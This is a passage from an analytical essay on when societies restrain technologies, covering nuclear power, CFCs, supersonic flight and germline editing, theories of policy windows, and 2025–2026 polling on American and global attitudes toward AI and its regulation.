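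The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows when the plans collapsed.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 |
| 1966–1971 | 109 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, so it can't have caused the fall in orders. Opponents had been challenging reactors in court long before the accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, litigation helped to halt major licensing decisions for 17 months, until May 1972. But utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, so the lawsuits had not yet deterred them.

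Slower growth in electricity use explains much more. In *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, Lane (1977) found that forecasters of the early 1970s mostly extended past trends. American electricity demand grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, and at that rate it would have reached 8.6 times its 1973 level by 2000. After oil prices jumped, growth slowed to 2.9 per cent a year, a rate that would only slightly more than double demand over the same 27 years. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have overestimated demand about fourfold. The AEC's lowest figure was more than eight times too high, which leaves a factor of about two to be explained by cost, opposition and everything else. This split is rough, because the AEC's low forecast may already have assumed some slowing.

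Canceled orders account for only part of the gap. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) counts 172 gigawatts of canceled plans. Even if utilities had also built all of these, the country would have had only about a third of the capacity in the AEC's low forecast.

Costs also rose. Gielecki and Hewlett report that plants begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those begun ten years earlier. Manufacturers had moved to much larger reactors before gaining much experience with small ones, and most American plants were custom designs. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision, caused 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

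The effects of cost and protest on nuclear power are hard to separate, because public pressure led to stricter safety rules, which forced builders to redo work. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attributes a tenfold rise in American nuclear construction costs to safety oversight. That probably overstates the effect of oversight, since Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of even the containment building, whose main purpose is safety.

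Elsewhere voters and governments stopped nuclear power more directly. In November 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters opposed opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, to close all its plants, and shut the last three in April 2023. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the growth of nuclear power fell sharply worldwide after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, mainly in democracies, and that fossil fuel companies' donations to American politicians became associated with votes against nuclear power after the accident. But American utilities had placed their last order in 1978, so Chernobyl cannot explain why they stopped ordering. Austria and Germany are therefore much better examples of deliberate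 restraint than the United States.

The American halt also did not apply to existing plants. These entrenched plants still produced about 18 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

AP's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that the federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart closed plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa, two of which have contracts to power data centers. The Pennsylvania plant is the reactor at Three Mile Island that the 1979 accident did not damage, and it ran until 2019. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the three plants' combined capacity at 2.25 gigawatts, about 2 per cent of the American nuclear total. The owners had closed the plants largely because their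 electricity was too expensive, and that reason disappeared once technology companies were willing to pay more.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. CFCs seemed indispensable rather than inevitable, because they were cheap, nonflammable and barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

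Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and to halve it from mid-1998. Governments tightened the treaty as evidence of ozone damage grew, and in 1992 they agreed that industrial countries would stop almost all use by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

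The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join could therefore lose foreign suppliers or customers. Without the trade restrictions, it might have gained from other countries' restraint. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

Most substitutes for CFCs were not yet for sale when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although people often say the protocol worked because substitutes existed. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could produce substitutes within about five years if it had a reason to, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The company also stood to gain, since the new chemicals would sell at higher prices and few rivals could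 make them. The prospect of regulation therefore helped create the substitutes that made it bearable.

Outsiders can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China took action against illegal producers. The main flaw was that many of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

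### Supersonic flight over land

In the 1960s, many people in aviation expected that passengers would soon fly faster than sound. Boeing designed the 747 so that airlines could easily convert it to carry freight, because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 of Boeing's planned supersonic airliners by 1969.

The problem was the sonic boom, a pressure wave that follows a supersonic aircraft along its whole path. For six months in 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City, making about eight booms a day. Roughly a quarter of the residents told interviewers they could never learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's aircraft in 1971, after a campaign over noise, pollution and cost. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United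 States.

The ban did not apply to flights over the ocean, so the British-French Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 entered airline service. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than a 747, and oil prices rose steeply in the year of the ban. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but airlines bought few Concordes even for ocean routes, which suggests that cost would have kept the aircraft rare anyway.

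In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with noise limits. A few months earlier the American company Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound without a boom that people on the ground could hear. The order therefore seems to reflect repair of the noise problem more than habituation to it. The old rule limited speed to prevent noise, and a direct limit on noise could protect people just as well if it is strict enough.

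### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a person's descendants inherit the change. After scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012, many expected somebody to try it on a baby soon. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children.

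Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating the first babies from gene-edited embryos. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. A survey of 106 countries published the following year found that 75 prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed them. In the United States, a clause in the yearly budget laws stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial of such pregnancies, so the restriction lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

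Scientists seem to have hardened against germline editing. The organizers of the 2018 conference where He Jiankui spoke called it too risky for now but thought it was time to plan a route toward trials. The organizers of the next conference, in 2023, said it remained unacceptable and did not repeat the call to plan for trials.

Investors have nonetheless funded work on embryo editing. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and the entrepreneur Cathy Tie started another company with a similar aim. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. That May, three gene-therapy organizations had called for a ten-year international moratorium.

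The restriction has held since He's experiments, as far as anyone knows. But enforcement is weak. He told several foreign scientists of his plans, and none of them stopped him. Demand is also low, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. If companies could reliably make children healthier or more intelligent, the present rules would be much harder to maintain.

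### Surveys of restraint

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that competition does not force countries to adopt every useful technology. Her example is germline editing, which she thinks could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it and have not needed a treaty to hold back. She also lists geoengineering, fracking and medical research among the valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics has slowed. She notes that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of a vaccine against strep A bacteria, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

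Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people think. Her examples are better evidence for the claim about choice than for the one about economic forces. For instance, a country that edited its embryos today would wait 20 years or more for any advantage, so its rivals have little to fear yet. Some of the technologies were also delayed rather than abandoned, though she counts a useful delay as a success.

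Maas collected a wider range of cases, with a longlist of about 160 candidates. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet computer network and a majority of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered. He thinks contemporaries saw many of these technologies as inevitable. But he attributes their end to many causes, such as cost, bureaucratic rivalry and political instability, and he finds genuine concern about risk or treaties decisive in only a few cases. His survey is good evidence that development of a technology often stops, but weaker evidence that people can stop it on purpose.

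The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By late 2023 the group had investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It had named CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible cases but had not studied them.

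### Conditions for restraint

Four conditions recur in the cases, though not all of them hold every time.

| Case | Producers | Substitute | Checking | Users' dependence when limits began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A small number of chemical companies | New chemicals, within a few years | Production records and air samples | Heavy, but they could switch |
| Supersonic flight over land | Two programs, British-French and Soviet | Ordinary jets | People could hear the boom | None |
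| New American reactors | Four main manufacturers | Coal and, later, gas | Builders could not hide a plant | None on plants not yet built |
| Germline editing | Few clinics, but many capable laboratories | Embryo testing for most couples | Poor | None |

Unlike these restrictions, Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, failed. Almost anyone could make alcohol, drinkers accepted no substitute, the police could not watch every cellar, and millions of people already drank. Secrecy can also defeat a ban that has only a few parties. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

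Favorable conditions do not guarantee a restriction. Cincinnati's 1923 proposal for speed governors on cars met most of these conditions, since streetcars offered an alternative and the city could have inspected cars, but it lost. The local car trade had united against it. By contrast, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, ended up supporting a global limit on them. A restriction seems to need an influential group that gains from it, as well as a workable rule.

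The main objection to applying these cases to AI is that restraint cost little in them. A reply to the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and recover its costs a few years later, so AI's benefits are much easier to realize than nuclear power's. AI Impacts agrees that developers will probably capture more of the value of AI than of nuclear power, since many of nuclear power's benefits, such as cleaner air, go to people who don't pay for them. Maas adds that AI developers earn money at each step, whereas many abandoned projects would have earned nothing until they were complete. The cases therefore give less reason for optimism about restricting AI than their number suggests.

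Nuclear weapons have been partly restricted. They are very useful to armies, yet most countries that considered them gave them up. Some of those countries had a substitute. South Korea abandoned its program in the 1970s under American pressure and kept American protection. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and none of the first five to build them has given them up. That record would be much less reassuring for AI if a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, which AI Impacts thinks is possible.

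## When do chances to regulate open and close?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, but only two years after scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. CFCs were damaging the ozone layer throughout, so the danger alone can't explain the timing.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, and that both are seldom true at once. At first people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the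 car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen its effect on city air. By the time the effect was obvious, too much depended on the car to change it easily.

Many analysts have tried to escape the dilemma by making better predictions. Collingridge thought they would fail because nobody can list the possible outcomes of a new technology, let alone give them probabilities. He advised people to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions they could easily correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo it quickly.

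Collingridge also described what makes a technology hard to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, the space shuttle and large irrigation schemes. Competition can make correction harder, because rival firms or countries may concentrate on improving one technology and stop looking at alternatives.

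Collingridge described a trap for energy planners that he called the "hedging circle". Planners who expect demand to grow build extra power stations to be safe. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Merton described, and it lasts only while customers keep responding. American demand, for example, slowed after 1973 despite the forecasts.

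### The price of flexibility

Suppose a region will need either 400 or 1,000 megawatts of new power. One large station that supplies all 1,000 costs $3 billion. Ten small ones cost $400 million each, or $4 billion in total, but the region can build them one at a time and stop when it has enough. If it needs only 400 megawatts, the small stations cost $1.6 billion and save $1.4 billion. If it needs all 1,000, they cost $1 billion extra. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is above about 42 per cent.

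Croy mainly objects that people need such a probability to decide how much to spend on flexibility, yet Collingridge denied that they could have one. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Mistakes are inevitable, but they may be too small to justify the expense of preparing for them. A less flexible approach may be better when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment.

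Collingridge replied that people can judge flexibility from the technology itself. Planners know that a station takes ten years to build, however little they know about future demand. From this they can work out which option is more flexible, but not whether the flexibility is worth its price. Croy proposes, more modestly, that people always include some easily corrected options among those they develop, and rely on these less as their predictions improve. He argues that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908.

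Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. They also doubt that small, reversible steps are enough for problems like climate change, which may need large changes quickly.

### When knowledge and control coincide

The dilemma assumes that knowledge improves as control weakens. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify and question its separate assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Cincinnati's vote on speed governors fits the dilemma poorly, because the harm was clear while the rule could still have worked. The dilemma fits the car's effect on the air much better, because scientists worked that out only in the 1950s. People can therefore recognize one of a technology's harms in time to regulate it and still miss another until later.

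The legal scholar Edward Parson developed this criticism most fully. His *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as varying separately, and sorts past risks into three kinds that societies managed fairly well and three that they had more trouble managing.

| Kind of risk | Knowledge of the risk | Ability to control it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology that causes harm in a familiar way | Good | Fair, after political fights | Air pollution from new engines |
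| Complex system with rare disasters | Limited | Strong, with few operators and wide support for safety | Airliners, nuclear plants |
| Potentially catastrophic experiment | Very poor | Strong, because public funders can halt research | Early genetic engineering |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Poor at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, CFCs |
| Harm that depends on how people react | Poor | Weak, because rules must change behavior | Smartphones, social media |
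| Loosely defined technology | Very poor | Weak, because rules easily miss their target | Nanotechnology, AI |

Parson's evidence is a broad reading of about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation. He doesn't claim that the groups are complete or distinct. He chose the features after seeing which risks turned out well, so the table could fit past cases better than future ones. He also concedes that a few decades without catastrophe may reflect luck, especially for the experiments. CFCs were in one of the difficult groups, but a slow and contentious process still led to a successful treaty.

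Regulation usually lags, even in the easier cases. Parson notes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The rules later caught up, but he warns that regulating late works only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible.

For risks that can't wait for better knowledge, Parson recommends that governments adopt rules before knowing exactly which ones they need, then tighten or loosen them as evidence comes in. He would also give expert agencies more authority, which he admits raises questions about democratic accountability. California's permits for driverless cars already work partly this way, since the state can close freeways to the cars and reopen them later.

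### Kingdon's three streams

A government may know about a harm and be able to reduce it, yet do nothing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain when governments act, based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transportation in and around the US federal government.

Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, accidents, statistics and complaints persuade officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticize and revise proposals, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government, pressure from organized groups and the national mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who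 spend time and money promoting a proposal and wait for a chance to join it to a problem.

A change in the problem or politics stream usually opens the window, but the policy stream determines which proposals officials can adopt while it is open. If drafting a workable rule takes a year and officials lose interest after four months, only a rule drafted beforehand has a chance. After the flash crash, regulators could turn quickly to trading pauses because exchanges already used them for the whole market. The proposal for frequent auctions appeared three years later.

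The belief that a technology is inevitable can affect a proposal well before then. Kingdon found that specialists discard ideas they consider technically unworkable, too expensive, or unlikely to win over politicians and the public. Specialists who think nobody can stop a technology have little reason to draft a law to stop it. When an accident shocks legislators into asking for options, the specialists offer milder proposals. People may then take the lack of a serious plan to stop the technology as proof that it was unstoppable.

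The belief that a technology is inevitable doesn't necessarily prevent all regulation. It may help supporters of moderate rules, who can argue that a technology that is here to stay needs supervision. Senator Blumenthal's proposal to license AI developers fits this pattern. The belief therefore narrows the choice of rules more often than it prevents regulation, so its influence is hard to see in a count of laws passed.

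Kingdon's account is a useful description, but he gave no measure of how much public concern or political support is enough. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn that researchers can mistake a metaphor such as the streams for a model, which makes it harder to develop testable theories.

### How long attention lasts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem typically rises and falls, and predicted that concern about the environment would fade. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle, and Matthew Cahn summarizes its five stages. At first only experts and advocates worry about a problem. A crisis then alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving it. Support softens as people realize what a solution would cost, and then intense interest declines. Finally the problem enters "a twilight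 realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many other people or a powerful few, and when the subject isn't exciting enough to hold an audience. Cars met the second condition more fully during the 1920s as more people bought them.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noticed that Downs had not settled whether the public sees the costs of solving a problem before or after a law passes. If it sees them before, the law may never pass, but if it sees them afterward, there may already be an agency with staff, a budget and people who rely on it. They looked for the cycle in 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body.

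Activity did come in bursts, which tended to occur when public concern peaked or just afterward. In energy, 40 of the 74 changes fell in the 1970s (which the study extends to mid-1982), the years of the oil crises. Peters and Hogwood also concluded that activity never fell back to its earlier level, and that in five policy areas it averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before.

That figure is probably too high. Their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" twelve and a half, which is part of why the 1970s contain more changes. The five areas also include education, which peaked in the 1970s by their count, so it has no later period to compare. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, is not among them. Dividing their counts by the number of years in each period gives a more mixed result.

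| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes a year before the peak | Changes a year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two, and the Cold War is an obvious reason for the rise in defense. Governments sometimes stay involved after the public loses interest, but the study doesn't show that they generally do. It also counts organizational changes, but an agency can be reorganized without a change in its rules.

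Frequent polls on gun control give a better idea of how fast a window closes than comparisons between decades. In December 2012, days after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, Gallup found that 58 per cent of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales. By October 2013 only 49 per cent did. In April 2013, a proposal to widen background checks for buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed. Most of the public still supported background checks, so fading concern is at most part of the reason it failed.

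### Do disasters lead to laws?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied events like these in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, and as either causing harm or revealing that greater harm is possible. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because many of them change nothing.

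He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their influence depended heavily on who was ready to use them. Environmental groups had long campaigned about oil spills. Congress had been deadlocked over a general oil spill law for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the law 17 months later. Hurricanes do far more damage, but hardly any citizens' groups campaign for rules that would reduce it.

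Birkland's definition also helps explain why some technologies go unregulated for so long. Cars killed thousands of Americans a year in the 1920s, but in separate accidents, each reported mainly in its own town. If social media harms teenagers, it does so gradually, and a leak of company documents drew more attention than any single injury. Several AI incidents in 2026 fit the definition better, but they may not lead to laws.

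*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) measured the effect of one kind of disaster by comparing American states that had a mass shooting with states that didn't, over about 25 years. Nobody can predict which state will have a shooting in a given year, so differences afterward probably come from the shooting. State legislators introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills in the year after a shooting.

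After shootings, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature. Shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions. The shootings did create chances to change the law, but the people in power used them to pursue what they already wanted. Guns divide Americans unusually sharply by party, so the result might be different for a less partisan technology.

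Disasters can also change individual politicians' positions for longer than they stay in the news. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress whose districts were hit by a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation in the next year, and that the change persisted. Those members also lost votes at the next election. Most of the response came from members who could best withstand losing votes, such as those with safe seats. Their support for bills does not mean that the bills became law.

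### Why some rules last

A rule passed during a burst of alarm has to survive after the alarm fades. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms after they became law. He argued that reforms last when they break up the arrangements that supported the old policy, and when people make investments that depend on the new one.

Airline deregulation was harder to reverse than the tax reform of 1986. Congress freed airlines to choose their routes and fares in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set them. Airlines then reorganized their networks around the new system, and many would have been worse off under the old one. The 1986 reform removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress could still restore the breaks, and few people had a strong reason to defend the simpler system. Lobbyists won new breaks over the following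 years, and the top income tax rate rose from 28 per cent to 39.6 per cent by 1993.

Safety rules can fail in the same way. Federal rules led carmakers to fit most 1974-model cars with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers found it infuriating, and Congress prohibited the requirement in October 1974. The belts would have saved lives, but nobody could identify the people they would have saved, while millions of drivers noticed the nuisance every day. No industry had much to lose from repeal either.

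The limits on CFCs were more secure because DuPont and others had invested in substitutes, which would have been worth much less if the old chemicals had returned. Rules, like technologies, can therefore become entrenched. This conflicts with Collingridge's advice. Governments that act early will make mistakes and need rules they can change, but a rule that is easy to change is also easy for an industry to weaken once the public stops watching. One compromise is to make the institution hard to abolish but its limits easy to adjust. The Montreal Protocol took roughly this approach, letting governments tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty each time.

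### Telling whether a window is open

Kingdon's work suggests several things an outsider can check. Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists signs that a window is opening, such as a newly recognized problem, a change of government or a shift in the national mood. A window may close when the problem seems solved, people think the effort is going nowhere, a crisis passes, an important official leaves, or no single proposal emerges. An outsider can also check how entrenched the technology is.

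| What to check | Sign that a window is open | Sign that it is closed or closing |
|---|---|---|
| Recent events | An accident that officials blame on existing rules | Officials say they have fixed the problem |
| Proposal | A finished draft with a sponsor | Several rival ideas and no text |
| Politics | A new government, or a committee with a vote scheduled | The sponsor has left or the session is ending |
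| Industry | Large firms disagree, or some would gain from a rule | Firms are united against it |
| Cost of change | Users could switch easily | Jobs, buildings or laws depend on the technology |

These signs are better at ruling out a window than at confirming one. A proposal with no text is unlikely to pass next month, but the Kids Online Safety Act and Cincinnati's speed-governor ordinance both failed despite having a finished text and many supporters.

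Chances to regulate are easiest to predict when they are scheduled. Elections have dates, and some laws expire unless legislators renew them, as with the American restriction on trials of edited embryos. Chances created by accidents are much harder to predict, because nobody knows when an accident will happen or whether anybody will manage to use it to pass regulation.

Most studies of policy windows explain a law that has already passed or a crisis that has already happened. This makes it easy to find three streams that met, since researchers can call a moment a window just because a law passed. In a fair test, observers would fill in a table like the one above for every serious accident over several years, before the outcome was known. Their predictions would also have to do better than always predicting "no law". If five accidents in 100 led to new laws, that prediction would be right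 95 times but would miss every window.

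## Is AI coming to seem inevitable?

Nobody knows yet how the argument over AI will end, so hindsight can't distort the search for the four routes as it does with cars. Americans are using AI more, but so far they remain alarmed. If they were coming to accept it as they came to accept cars, their alarm should be fading.

In late September 2026 the polling center AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 per cent thought it too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had reported 63 per cent saying too quickly, 2 per cent too slowly and 16 per cent not sure. But among people who gave a view, 75 per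 cent said "too quickly" in February and about 65 per cent said "too fast" in September, so the two polls can't show whether this opinion became more or less common.

A poll question repeated over time is a better guide. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives six years of answers to a question about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

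| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 per cent | 45 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 2022 | 38 per cent | 46 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 2023 | 52 per cent | 36 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2024 | 51 per cent | 38 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 2025 | 50 per cent | 38 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2026 | 52 per cent | 37 per cent | 9 per cent |

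Concern about AI jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has barely moved since. Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and has since changed the wording, which may explain part of the jump. The change in wording can't explain why concern then stayed flat while millions of people started using AI.

For a while another series did look like habituation. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. It rose back to 39 per cent in 2026, although more people than before called themselves knowledgeable about AI. Adults under 30 changed most, with their share rising from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

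Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. He also cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are more telling, because a respondent can easily be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

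### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than much of the world. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries that Gallup surveyed, though people in Western countries were quite worried. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports on a separate Pew survey of 37 countries, where concern was most widespread in the richer ones and had grown in some places. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect AI to improve medicine and also to put a relative out of work.

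Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 and found support for regulating AI in all seven countries. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent also chose between pairs of invented proposals. Features of the proposals, such as whether the aim was safety or innovation, varied at random so that the effect of each could be measured. Respondents chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it fell just short of statistical significance.

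Support for regulation doesn't show that people think AI is controllable, since a person can want strict rules and still expect them to fail.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

In 2024 Haslberger and colleagues reported that using generative AI made attitudes toward it more positive in an experiment with 1,041 British adults. If that result holds generally, public attitudes should slowly improve as more people use AI, as may have happened with some San Franciscans who rode in driverless taxis.

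Americans have become more pessimistic about AI even as more of them use it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

The experiment's result and the trend are compatible. Over that year the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent, so newcomers made up about 6 per cent of adults. Even if trying AI had turned half of them from pessimists into optimists, the pessimists' share would have fallen by only three points. Something else had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Concern about jobs is a likely cause, since the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent.

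People can also learn about only some of their worries by using a chatbot. They can see that it writes a decent letter, but not whether employers will need fewer letter writers or whether the next model will stay under control. Gallup found that Americans had become less likely since 2023 to say that AI is worse than people at driving or giving medical advice, so they have noticed the improvement. But many of them may find AI more worrying as it becomes more capable.

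Using AI may not teach people much about AI, either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in the summer of 2026, use seemed to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The survey, which relied on volunteers from online panels, compared different people, so the reason could also be that confident people use AI more.

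On this evidence, repair and habituation are not yet making Americans more favorable to AI. AI has become more useful and more people know it well, but approval hasn't risen.

### Users, money and shareholders

A technology can become more entrenched even when people don't approve of it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), between April and November 2025 the share of Americans who, in their personal lives, used AI daily rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent.

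Use is a poor measure of dependence, though. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 21 per cent said AI affected their daily lives a lot, about the same as the year before. Most people who ask a chatbot about a recipe could go back to a search engine tomorrow. Dependence in the workplace is harder to judge. A sudden ban would be very expensive for a firm that has let its junior programmers go and built its procedures around AI agents, and the firm would have to hire and train people before it could comply.

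Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, most of it for AI and cloud computing. Much of this investment would lose its value within several years if the companies stopped replacing their chips.

Ordinary savers also have a stake. About six in ten American adults own shares, many of them through retirement funds, and at the end of 2025 seven companies deeply involved in AI made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. Someone with $60,000 in a fund that tracks the index had about $20,000 in those seven, and would lose $5,000 if a strict law cut their value by a quarter. Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 gave another group something to lose by letting investors buy directly into a company whose main business is AI models.

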